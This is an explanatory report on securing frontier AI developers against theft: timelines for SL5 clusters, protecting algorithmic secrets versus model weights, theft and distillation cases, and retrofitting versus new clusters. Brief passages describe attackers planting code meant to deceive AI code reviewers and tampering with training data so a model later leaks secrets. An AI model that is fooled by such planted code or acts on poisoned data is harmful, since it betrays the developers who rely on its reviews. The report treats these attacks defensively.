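The trial in the worked schedule needs vetted staff, signed code and installed equipment. If each has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, and delays in one are unrelated to delays in the others, the chance that all three are ready is about 51 percent. If the same shortage of engineers causes several of the delays, the chance of starting on time is somewhat higher, but the shortage can also hold up all three at once.

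Shortening the schedule makes this problem worse. In the original schedule the building has six months to spare, so the start of installation usually depends only on the chips. In the shortened one the chips and the building are both due in month 31, so a delay to either holds up installation. A developer that needs the cluster by a fixed date should plan to finish some months early. It can also start the jobs that have slack as early as possible, so that only the chips and the building are likely to cause delays.

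### Can AI speed up the work?

AI is already good at writing, translating and checking code, so it could make the move to signed code much faster. In the worked schedule, though, the cluster would still take 47 months. If AI cut the software job from 12 months to two, the code would be ready in month nine, but the trial would still start in month 41, when the equipment is installed. The engineers would have more time for other work.

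AI can help with more than software, though. It can search a company's storage for copies of the weights, draft requirements, compare designs with building rules and look for weaknesses during attack tests. Suppose it cuts the inventory from three months to one, the design from four to two and the trial from six to three. All three jobs are critical, so the whole schedule shrinks by seven months, to 40.

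Chip design also includes a lot of software-like work, such as describing circuits in code and checking them for errors. If AI takes six months off the chip job as well, the cluster is ready after 34 months, two months before the end of 2029. AI could then achieve about as much as all the construction changes in the table, without needing a smaller hall or weaker chips.

These savings are guesses, and some of the work is hard to speed up. AI can prepare a permit application in an afternoon, but an official still has to approve it. A factory needs time to make chips, and a trial has to last long enough for staff to practice the new procedures and for rare faults to appear. Managers also have to agree on what to protect and how much to spend, which may take longer than writing the design.

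Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may plant code written to deceive the AI systems that check it. A developer that uses AI to approve code for the weight enclaves therefore needs some way to check the AI's reviews, such as a second system or a human review of the most sensitive parts. These extra checks use up some of the time that AI review saves.

The bigger difficulty is that faster AI also changes when developers will need the security. The Task Force expects them to need SL5 when AI can do most AI research, and an AI that can halve the time for chip checks and security design is probably close to that point. Such an AI may also help attackers. Thiergart mentioned a case from May 2025 in which someone used an OpenAI model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Nevo expects attackers to adopt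 such tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate and approve them first.

Suppose AI shortens the schedule from 47 months to 34, but also moves the date the work is needed from the end of 2029 to the end of 2028. The developer would finish 10 months late, compared with 11 months late without AI. AI assistance is a good reason to revise the schedule often, but not to start later, because a developer can't count on the security work speeding up more than the AI research does.

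### What if the need never comes?

A developer that starts now may spend a great deal on protection it never needs. AI progress could slow, or governments could take over the most sensitive work. The rules could also change, leaving the developer with a building that meets an outdated draft. In early 2024, Ladish made a rough guess that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. A company that paid this would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't, and even a much smaller share would be hard to justify for a need that might never arise.

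The usual answer is to spend in stages, because the early jobs cost little compared with the building and the chips. Suppose the inventory and the design cost $20 million out of a total of $5 billion. They would take up 15 percent of the schedule but only 0.4 percent of the money. If the developer drops the project after seven months, it loses $20 million but still has an inventory that helps protect its existing systems. If it puts off the work for seven months and then needs the cluster, it is seven months late and can't easily make up the time.

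With new chips on the original schedule, the developer can start the building any time from month 7 to month 13 without delaying the cluster. It could use those six months to see how AI progresses and whether the supplier has really agreed to the chip features. But waiting until month 13 uses up all the building's slack, so any later construction problem would delay the cluster. With existing chips there is no slack, so the developer has to decide to build in month 7.

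Some of the later spending would also keep its value. A secure hall can run ordinary AI work if nobody needs its full protection, so the developer would waste only the extra cost of security. Nevo makes a similar case for his proposed small pilot site, which could serve government clients with sensitive work until an emergency arose. He also argues that developing these options does not by itself slow AI research, since most restrictions on researchers would begin only when a developer decided to use the options.

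Dividing the work into stages can delay it if each stage ends with a long pause for approval. Three pauses of four months would add a year to the critical path. A developer can avoid most of this delay by setting the conditions for the next stage in advance and continuing cheap work, such as talks with suppliers and permit applications, while managers decide.

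## Do algorithmic secrets need protection earlier than weights?

Even on the fastest schedule above, the secure cluster won't be ready until 2029. It can protect a model trained there from the first day, but it can't protect a training method that researchers discover in 2027 and discuss in an ordinary office. Some people therefore want developers to secure their algorithmic secrets first, while others would start with the weights.

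### The argument for secrets first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that algorithmic secrets need protection earlier than weights. He thought a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it. He expected better models to replace GPT-4 within a few years, leaving its weights worth very little.

Aschenbrenner expected the methods that developers were discovering at the time to last longer. He thought developers would run out of useful internet text to train on, but were already inventing techniques to get past this limit, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data (training material that models write). Later systems, including ones powerful enough to matter in a war, would depend on those techniques.

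A company also can't take back an idea once a rival has learned it. A stolen model loses value once the developer trains a better one, but a rival can use the idea in every model it trains afterwards.

Aschenbrenner concluded that secrets need the strongest protection years before weights do. He predicted that American developers would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, which means by about June 2026. But he thought the work on protecting weights should also start immediately, because it would take years.

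Protecting secrets and protecting weights can both be urgent, because the work has to start well before the protection is needed. The need date for a secret is the day someone discovers it, and the need date for weights is the day a model exists that a state would make a serious effort to steal. Suppose researchers will discover an important method on January 1, 2027, and need-to-know rules take six months to set up. Suppose also that the first model worth a state's effort will exist at the end of 2029, and the secure cluster takes 47 months, as in the worked schedule. The company would have to start on the cluster by the end of January 2026 and on the rules by July 1, 2026.

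| Asset | Need date | Lead time | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method | January 2027 | 6 months | July 2026 |
| The weights | End of 2029 | 47 months | February 2026 |

The company needs protection for the weights in place three years later than for the method, but it has to start work on the weights five months earlier because that work takes much longer.

Researchers keep making discoveries, so there is no single deadline for protecting algorithmic secrets. A company that starts a year late may lose that year's methods, but it can still protect the next year's.

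Methods can become obsolete too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note in their 2026 RAND study of algorithmic secrets that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest for the few methods that stay useful through several generations of models.

### How secrets leak, according to RAND's experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of weights and added six:

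- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Half of the 20 workshop participants met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others contributed in their own time. As in the 2024 study, experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out. The researchers then adjusted the levels that seemed too weak or needlessly strong. Only one participant listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the study is a better guide to how secrets leak than to which secrets matter, which is left to each developer to decide.

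The participants worried most about people leaking secrets. A spy at a conference dinner might ask a researcher why a well-known technique didn't work for them. The researcher may see this as ordinary shop talk and answer, saving a rival months of failed experiments. Researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret.

Because one sentence might be enough to reveal an algorithmic secret, a thief can also use methods that could never extract terabytes of weights. The study cites a 2014 experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered speech from high-speed video of everyday objects, such as a bag of chips, that vibrated slightly when people talked.

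Even the most valuable secrets can be hard to guard. Workshop participants pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The example is hypothetical, since Google published that idea in 2017.

### What each insight security level adds

The main defense in RAND's framework is compartmentalization, which limits how much a thief can learn from any one person or computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company whose training team has found a cheaper way to train models. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data. The last column of the table shows how her request would be handled at each level, using the study's general rules for the top two.

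| Level | Attacker | Some of the additions | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on networks and key devices | She opens the recipe herself, as any employee could |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted devices, access by role, security training, exit procedures | Her manager asks the training team, which sends a summary |
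| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Sensitivity labels, no personal devices or removable drives for AI research, monitoring for unusual behavior | An approved colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
| ISL4 | Routine state operations | Isolated networks, shielded and soundproof rooms, travel rules, reporting of relationships | The recipe has its own encryption keys, and the operating system blocks unapproved copies |
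| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Staff with security clearances, buildings to SCIF standards, no remote work | Two people check and carry any data between the teams, and nobody belongs to both |

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, much of which many developers probably follow already. Defense contractors and other security-conscious companies work under rules similar to ISL3's. A developer can therefore follow part of Aschenbrenner's advice at modest cost.

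ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a developer works, and reaching them might require government help. At ISL5, staff might have to live on or next to the site. Only people cleared by one country could learn the protected secrets, and foreign nationals would have no routine access. These restrictions would be very hard for a developer that relies on researchers from abroad.

### How much is a lead in methods worth?

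Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers language models and credits the improvement to better methods. If a developer's methods are L months ahead of a rival's, the rival needs

2^(L/8)

times as much computing power to match it.

| Lead in months | Computing power the rival needs |
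|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 times as much |
| 8 | 2 times |
| 16 | 4 times |
| 24 | 8 times |
| 36 | 23 times |

If the developer spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model, a rival 24 months behind would have to spend $8 billion to match it. A thief who gave the rival all of the developer's methods would save the rival $7 billion on that one model.

A single theft would usually give the rival much less. If the 24-month lead comes from six equally useful methods, each cuts the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.4, so a rival that steals one still needs 5.7 times as much computing power as the developer. The developer also keeps making discoveries, so even a rival that steals everything starts falling behind again unless it can keep stealing.

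Aschenbrenner estimated that keeping secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. At RAND's rate of algorithmic progress, a developer would need a lead of 27 to 53 months to gain that much. Aschenbrenner did expect American developers to be years ahead by default, if they could defend their secrets.

Security can't preserve a lead that would disappear anyway. Suppose nobody steals a developer's new method. A rival would discover it independently after 10 months, a former employee would take it to a competitor after 14, and the developer would publish it after 18. The secret then lasts 10 months, and a full lead of that length is worth a factor of 2.4. Stricter rules for departing staff would not extend the lead, because the rival would discover the method before the former employee shared it.

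The eight-month figure also comes from a period when developers published much of their work. Methods they have kept secret since then may be worth more or less. If AI speeds up research so that the halving takes only four months, an eight-month lead becomes worth a factor of four instead of two. But rivals with good AI of their own would probably also rediscover methods sooner, which would shorten the lead.

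### The argument for weights first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks the weights need protection first. In an online discussion, he wrote that a developer whose AI makes AI research ten times faster should have SL5 protection against theft of the weights. Soon afterwards, it would need the same level of protection for its algorithmic secrets and against unauthorized use of its models, such as a foreign government secretly running weapons research on the developer's own chips.

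Greenblatt doesn't explain why weights come first, but a good reason is that a model that can do a researcher's work can also rediscover methods. A thief who copies the model gets a research workforce immediately, but would still have to train a model after stealing only a method.

Aschenbrenner shares this fear. He worried most that someone would steal an automated AI researcher just before it set off a period of very rapid progress. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Greenblatt describes what a developer needs once AI is doing most of the research, while Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned with the years before that.

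RAND judged in 2024 that weights are also easier to protect than algorithmic secrets, and limits on outbound data work only for weights. If security work on secrets achieves little, a developer may do better to spend its money on protecting weights, even when the secrets are more valuable.

Suppose losing the secrets would cost $2 billion and losing the weights $1 billion. A year's work on the weights lowers the chance of theft by 40 percentage points, while the same work on secrets lowers it by 10. The work on weights then prevents an expected loss of

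0.4 × $1 billion = $400 million,

and the work on secrets prevents

0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million.

If the work on secrets lowered the chance by 30 points, it would prevent $600 million in expected losses and should come first. Nobody has measured these percentages. Cheap measures, such as need-to-know rules, could well prevent more loss when they protect secrets, and expensive measures when they protect weights.

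Even weights may be too hard to protect against the strongest attackers. Greenblatt aimed for an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal them over two years. Someone with a background in security replied that no known measures could achieve this for a file in use, and that no company would accept the isolation required.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer has to reach a suitable security level for its models before adding measures to protect secrets, partly because a thief can work out some methods from the weights. They accept that a company might choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its secrets if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

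However, the same study describes some algorithmic secrets as more valuable in certain respects than any single model, because a rival can apply them to successive generations of models. A thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a secret could still sell it to someone who has them.

Much of the work, including vetting, hardware security keys and exit procedures, makes both weights and secrets harder to steal. The order therefore matters most for measures that mainly protect secrets, such as soundproof meeting rooms, travel rules and strict limits on what colleagues tell one another.

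### What the theft cases show

The best-documented theft of AI secrets happened before Aschenbrenner's forecast, and he mentioned it. The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, describes how Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During this time he was secretly in talks to join one Chinese technology company and then set up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

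The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They would help a company make better use of its computing power, but they didn't contain the kind of new training methods Aschenbrenner was most worried about.

A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August 2026 the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He upheld the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

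The case is therefore poor evidence of Chinese state espionage, but it raises concerns about company security. A disorganized thief kept uploading files for almost a year, and he still worked at Google eight months after the last of these uploads, when he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

Ding's punishment may not deter many people either. The judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The US later sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

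Courts can be much harsher. Peter Williams, a senior manager at a US defense contractor, was sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling parts of secret hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months for Selling Stolen Trade Secrets*. His case shows that even senior staff at a company used to handling government secrets may sell small, valuable pieces of technical knowledge, though it did not involve AI.

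American AI companies also accuse former employees of taking secrets to competitors. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material and accepted a job at OpenAI. Secrets that move between American companies don't directly help China, but more people could then leak them.

These cases involve people who got caught. A skilled intelligence service would try to leave no evidence that could be used in court, so the number of convictions is a poor measure of how many secrets it has obtained.

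### Did China steal the reasoning breakthrough?

Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be central to the next advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of the details secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, with a paper explaining its training method.

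So a key breakthrough had reached China well within Aschenbrenner's 24 months, but there is no public evidence that anyone stole it. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1. Anyone who used o1 could also see that it spent longer on hard problems, and OpenAI had said publicly that it used reinforcement learning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the basic concept of reasoning models among the ideas that outsiders can easily notice.

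DeepSeek most likely discovered the main idea independently, helped by these public clues. With stricter secrecy, OpenAI might have hidden useful details, but it couldn't have hidden that the approach worked without keeping the model from customers. Once DeepSeek published its paper, every developer could read a working method.

### How rivals copy abilities through ordinary accounts

Chinese companies have another way to learn from American models, called distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

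NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) names those three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of how the six companies develop AI and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but not for the original R1. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Still, Anthropic and the agencies describe very large campaigns, and distillation probably helped Chinese developers considerably.

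Distillation gives a rival examples of good answers, and sometimes of the reasoning behind them, without explaining how the developer trained the model. Shielded rooms and need-to-know rules don't prevent it, because the rival gets the answers through the developer's ordinary service. The NSA, CISA and FBI instead recommend watching for suspicious accounts, subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. A developer can probably begin most of this within months.

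### What the gap between US and Chinese models can tell us

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, which suggests that American secrets are worth less than years of progress or that some have leaked. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Mozilla report that put Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four months behind the leading American ones. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, late November 2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

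Other estimates measure the gap between the US and China in performance instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the research group Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026. It had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. A performance gap doesn't translate directly into months, because a model that is a few points behind on tests can still need a long time to catch up.

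If the whole gap of four to nine months came from methods, it would be equivalent to having 1.4 to 2.2 times as much computing power, far below Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100. But the gap also depends on chips, data, talent and money, so the formula can't show how much of it comes from methods.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, separates what China develops at home from what it gets from the United States. The first group includes China's own chips, researchers and data, and the second includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and researchers who return from abroad. Tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American developers slowed down. They pay particular attention to distillation because it may matter a great deal and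 may be possible to reduce.

Splitting the evidence by route also helps to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast.

| Route to China | Evidence by late 2026 | Would protecting secrets have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by employees | Ding's theft of chip and software secrets in 2022 and 2023 | Yes, by restricting access and checking uploads |
| State espionage | No confirmed public case of a stolen training breakthrough | Possibly, but only strong measures would stop a capable service |
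| Independent discovery | DeepSeek's algorithm from before o1 | No |
| Clues from released models | The visible behavior of o1 | Only by delaying or limiting the release |
| Distillation | Millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts | No, this takes checks on accounts and answers |

Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that China would soon have methods for the next generation of AI. We don't know whether American developers leaked them. China's small gap with the US doesn't settle this, because independent discovery and distillation could account for much of China's progress. China seems to have ways of keeping up without leaks, which weakens his estimate of how much secrecy is worth.

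Developers could collect better evidence themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "canary traps" at ISL4, where different groups of staff receive slightly different versions of a confidential document. If one version turns up outside the company, the developer knows there was a leak and roughly where it started. This works only if the developer sees the stolen version, which is unlikely when a rival uses it privately.

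### Do today's weights still matter little?

Aschenbrenner's claim that weights didn't matter much yet was reasonable in 2024, when GPT-4 could help programmers but could do little AI research. The claim is much weaker now that AI models write most of the code at leading developers and do a growing share of the research. Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model to help develop the next one.

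How much that helps depends on how good the model is. Suppose a rival uses a stolen model for six months before its own models catch up. If the stolen model makes research 50 percent faster than the rival's own would, the rival makes nine months of progress in six and gains three months. At RAND's rate, those three months are equivalent to 1.3 times as much computing power. If the model made research ten times faster, the rival would make 60 months of progress and gain 54.

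The second figure is probably too high, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and more AI workers can't fully replace it. Greenblatt recognizes this limit but would still want SL5 at that point. Stealing a model could therefore go from moderately useful to decisive within a few model generations, while the buildings and chips that would protect it take years to build.

The most important model to protect may be one the developer hasn't released. A rival can already get much of a public model's ability through ordinary or fraudulent accounts, though stealing the weights would also let it run the model without safeguards or the risk of losing access. Theft may be the only way to use an unreleased model. A developer can therefore start by putting its best internal research models behind its strictest controls, even if it can't yet protect every copy of its older ones.

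Secrets still need protection earlier than weights, since researchers are discovering useful methods now. But the deadline for protecting weights has moved closer, and Anthropic has already delayed training its next model partly to improve security. If models worth a state's serious effort to steal exist today, a developer on the 47-month schedule should have started in January 2023. The urgency of protecting secrets doesn't justify delaying the order for secure chips. The developer can introduce need-to-know rules and send its requirements to a chip supplier in the same month, because the two jobs need mostly different people.

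## Is it better to secure new clusters or retrofit existing research environments?

Need-to-know rules protect the offices and networks that researchers already use, while secure chips go into a cluster that the developer has yet to build. A developer with limited money and few senior engineers has to decide how to divide them between retrofitting its existing research environment while people work there and securing a new cluster, which could take most of its effort.

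### Why old environments are hard to clean up

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues write that hardened buildings, special hardware and similar capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". IAPS adds that including security from the outset is simpler and cheaper, and is sometimes the only way to get it. Neither gives figures for the difference in cost.

Another problem with existing research systems is that nobody knows everything they contain. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own computers and laptops. A network that has grown for years probably also has connections that someone set up for a project and forgot. Nevo writes that a leading developer's code can run to billions of lines, far more than its engineers can check by hand.

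To secure an old network, engineers have to find every stray copy and forgotten connection. Any they miss stays open to attackers, and nobody notices. A new network starts empty, and engineers add only what they have approved. If they leave out a program that a researcher needs, the researcher will complain the same day. Engineers can still approve something harmful by mistake, but they don't have to search for things they don't know about.

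A new network can also be simpler. Thiergart argued that complexity gives attackers more ways in, and that developers will have to reduce it radically to reach SL5. In an old system, every program has users who will object if someone removes it.

### How the SL5 network works

The draft standard calls for researchers to develop, train and use models on a separate, air-gapped research network, meaning one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. No part of it is open to the public, so a company that sells access to its models has to provide that access from other systems.

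The network can cover several sites. An office in San Francisco can connect to a data center in another state through encrypted links if both meet the building rules. This matters because, according to Thiergart, leading engineers don't want to move to a data center in the desert.

Software screens outside data for hidden attacks in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. The developer records which version of the software checked each file so that it can recheck old files when the software improves. According to the draft, even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

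The weight enclaves are inside the research network, each cut off from the rest of it except through a controlled connection. They are used only for work that has to read the weights directly, such as training, running or fine-tuning a model, or studying its internal workings. All code there must be tested and signed, so the draft bans interactive coding, in which researchers type a few lines and run them immediately.

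Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the research network. For example, a protected model in an enclave can write a plan to test a new training method and send it to a less capable model outside the enclave, which turns the plan into code. The code runs on a confined machine with few privileges, and the results go back to the protected model. Because the code never has access to the weights, nobody has to sign it before it runs.

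Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how fast data can leave, and software can't raise the cap. The difficulty is to set it low enough to stop a thief and high enough for the work. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model work as automated researchers, and each writes 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token. Together they produce

10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 megabytes, per second.

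A connection that can carry all of this could also carry 200 gigabytes in 28 hours, enough to steal the usable part of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. The draft suggests that the enclave remove the models' intermediate work before sending the rest of the text. If that work is 90 percent of the text, the developer can set the cap ten times lower, and the theft takes 12 days. If only plans and summaries leave, and they make up 1 percent of the text, it takes almost four months. The draft also suggests moving programs that need a lot of the models' output into the enclave. It acknowledges that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

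### Training across several buildings

Each weight enclave has to fit in one building, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the cap has to be moved on encrypted drives.

This is a serious obstacle to training one model at several sites. Groups of chips work out changes to the model's weights and regularly combine them. Suppose the chips in one building combine 2 terabytes of changes every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day. A courier could easily carry 2 terabytes to another building, but perhaps only once a day.

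Thiergart and colleagues write that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule or need very different methods. In their one speculative example, sites run reinforcement learning separately and exchange their changes by courier once a day. Reinforcement learning may suit this better than other training because the model spends much of the time attempting problems, which each site can do alone. But the sites' copies of the model would diverge between deliveries, and nobody knows how much this would harm the model.

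The draft leaves open whether even several encryptors in a row can make long-distance connections safe against a state. If they can, later versions could relax the rule.

Under the present rule, retrofitting is a poor way to get a large secure training cluster. A developer with chips in a dozen buildings could shield every building, but the resulting dozen enclaves couldn't easily train a model together. One large new site avoids this problem, and the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power.

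### How growth favors new clusters

Rapid growth means that today's clusters will soon be a small part of what a developer uses. Suppose its computing capacity multiplies by m each year. After t years it has m^t times as much as today, so the share built after today is

1 − m^(−t).

If a developer's capacity doubles every year, securing everything it adds would cover half of its total capacity after one year and three-quarters after two, without retrofitting any existing buildings.

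Leading developers are growing faster than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That capacity roughly tripled each year, and the estimated computing power about quadrupled because newer chips do more with the same electricity. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth in spending on computing at four times a year for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, across the whole industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

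| Growth in capacity per year | Share built after the decision: 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3 times | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 4 times | 75% | 94% | 98% |

A developer can't secure all the capacity it adds from now on, because its next buildings are already under construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Suppose a building cycle takes two years, capacity triples each year and the developer has one unit of capacity today. If it changes its designs now, the first secure buildings open in two years, when it has nine units of unsecured capacity. If it waits for the next cycle, they open in four years, when it has 81. Waiting one cycle therefore leaves the developer with nine times as much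 capacity to retrofit or keep away from sensitive work.

Much of the old capacity may never need SL5. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. A developer with the same split could move all its research and training to secure clusters once they made up half its capacity, and keep serving users from the old clusters if the models it serves don't need SL5. With capacity tripling each year, the developer would reach that point less than eight months after it began adding only secure capacity.

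These calculations depend on rapid growth continuing. Three more years of tripling would take OpenAI from 1.9 gigawatts to about 51, enough for about 40 million American homes, so the pace will probably slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a data center of $10 billion or more takes two to three. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, just 56 percent of it would be less than two years old, and retrofitting would matter more.

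New capacity also isn't always in new buildings. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use, so the owner decides how the building is constructed. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, the Memphis cluster that xAI opened in 2024. The formula would count this as recent growth for Anthropic, even though the building existed before the arrangement. A developer that rents has to get its requirements into the contract before the owner builds, much as it has to request chip features before tapeout.

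### What a new cluster leaves unprotected

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so a developer with 94 percent of its capacity in secure buildings is still exposed if the same model is also in the other 6 percent. Until the new cluster opens, every model is in the old environment.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a state has a 20 percent chance each year of stealing the weights of a developer's best model from the existing environment. A retrofit takes six months and lowers the chance to 10 percent a year. A new cluster takes four years and lowers it to 2 percent. Only the retrofit would help protect the developer's best models during those four years, while the new cluster would give later models stronger protection.

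| Approach | Chance of a theft in the first four years | Chance of a theft in the next six years |
|---|---|---|
| New cluster only | 59% | 11% |
| Retrofit only | 38% | 47% |
| Both | 38% | 11% |

The new cluster does not protect the models of the first four years, and the retrofit is much too weak to protect later ones. Which matters more depends on when the most dangerous models arrive. If automated AI research comes within four years, only the retrofit will be in place in time. If it comes later, the new cluster matters more, because a model stolen then would be worth far more to a rival.

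Much of what makes the old environment insecure would carry over to the new one. The same researchers would work there, with the same habits and knowledge of the company's methods. A dishonest employee who passes a weak background check today will have access to the new building too. Changing how people work takes years, as Google and Microsoft found, so a developer that waits for the new building to start this work will open it with untrained staff.

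Old code causes similar trouble, because engineers who copy the company's programs into the new network also copy any flaws and any backdoors that an attacker has planted. The air gap makes it harder for planted code to send data out, but the code could still spoil a training run. Nevo wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop tools that rewrite existing software to do the same job with fewer weaknesses, and that replace insecure components with verified ones. They would build on a DARPA program that translates old code into a safer programming language. A developer could use the tools on its present systems and then move the improved code to the new ones.

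Researchers may also prefer to stay on the old cluster, because the new network's rules slow their work and prevent them from working at home. A team with a deadline will probably use the old cluster if it still can. Managers can forbid this, and they can also make the new cluster more attractive by putting the newest chips there. At the growth rates above, the old cluster would soon have only a small share of the computing power, and ambitious projects would have to move.

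### Do late fixes really cost far more?

The case for building security in from the start relies partly on a belief that problems cost much more to fix later. Software engineers have taught this since the 1970s, and one widely copied chart shows the cost of fixing a mistake rising a hundredfold between the first plans and the finished product.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the belief that delay makes mistakes harder to fix, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their working time in minutes, excluding interruptions, and recorded the stages at which each mistake was introduced and removed. The researchers calculated the average time spent removing each mistake and found that late fixes did not take consistently or substantially longer than early ones.

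They also found that the evidence for the old belief was weak. Most publications that repeated it relied on one book from 1981. Another paper listed nine "studies" in support, but only one used data from real projects, and four were made-up examples.

The new result has limits too. The typical project lasted about two months and had six or seven people. All the teams used a method that requires early and frequent reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. The study covers mistakes that teams fixed before delivery, whereas an AI developer that retrofits a research network is changing a system already in use. In earlier online workshops for industry experts, participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects, fixes after delivery cost more than 100 times as much as early ones, but they didn't provide the underlying data.

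Other cases that Menzies and colleagues collected suggest why the results differ. At a NASA center, certain minor faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. On a missile defense system with a million lines of code, changes to the design took about twice as much work as changes to the code or the tests. A fix seems to take more work when other work depends on the part that has to change. Engineers can add a missing login check at any time because little else depends on it, but they have to rearrange much more to divide a network that hundreds of programs use.

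### The bugged embassy in Moscow

Buildings are an extreme case of how hard retrofitting can be, because walls support whatever is above them. In 1972 the United States agreed to let a Soviet contractor build the structure of its new Moscow embassy from Soviet materials. Soviet intelligence hid listening devices inside the structural parts. *Embassy Moscow* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, describes how engineers who tried to remove the devices began to worry that the building would no longer be sound.

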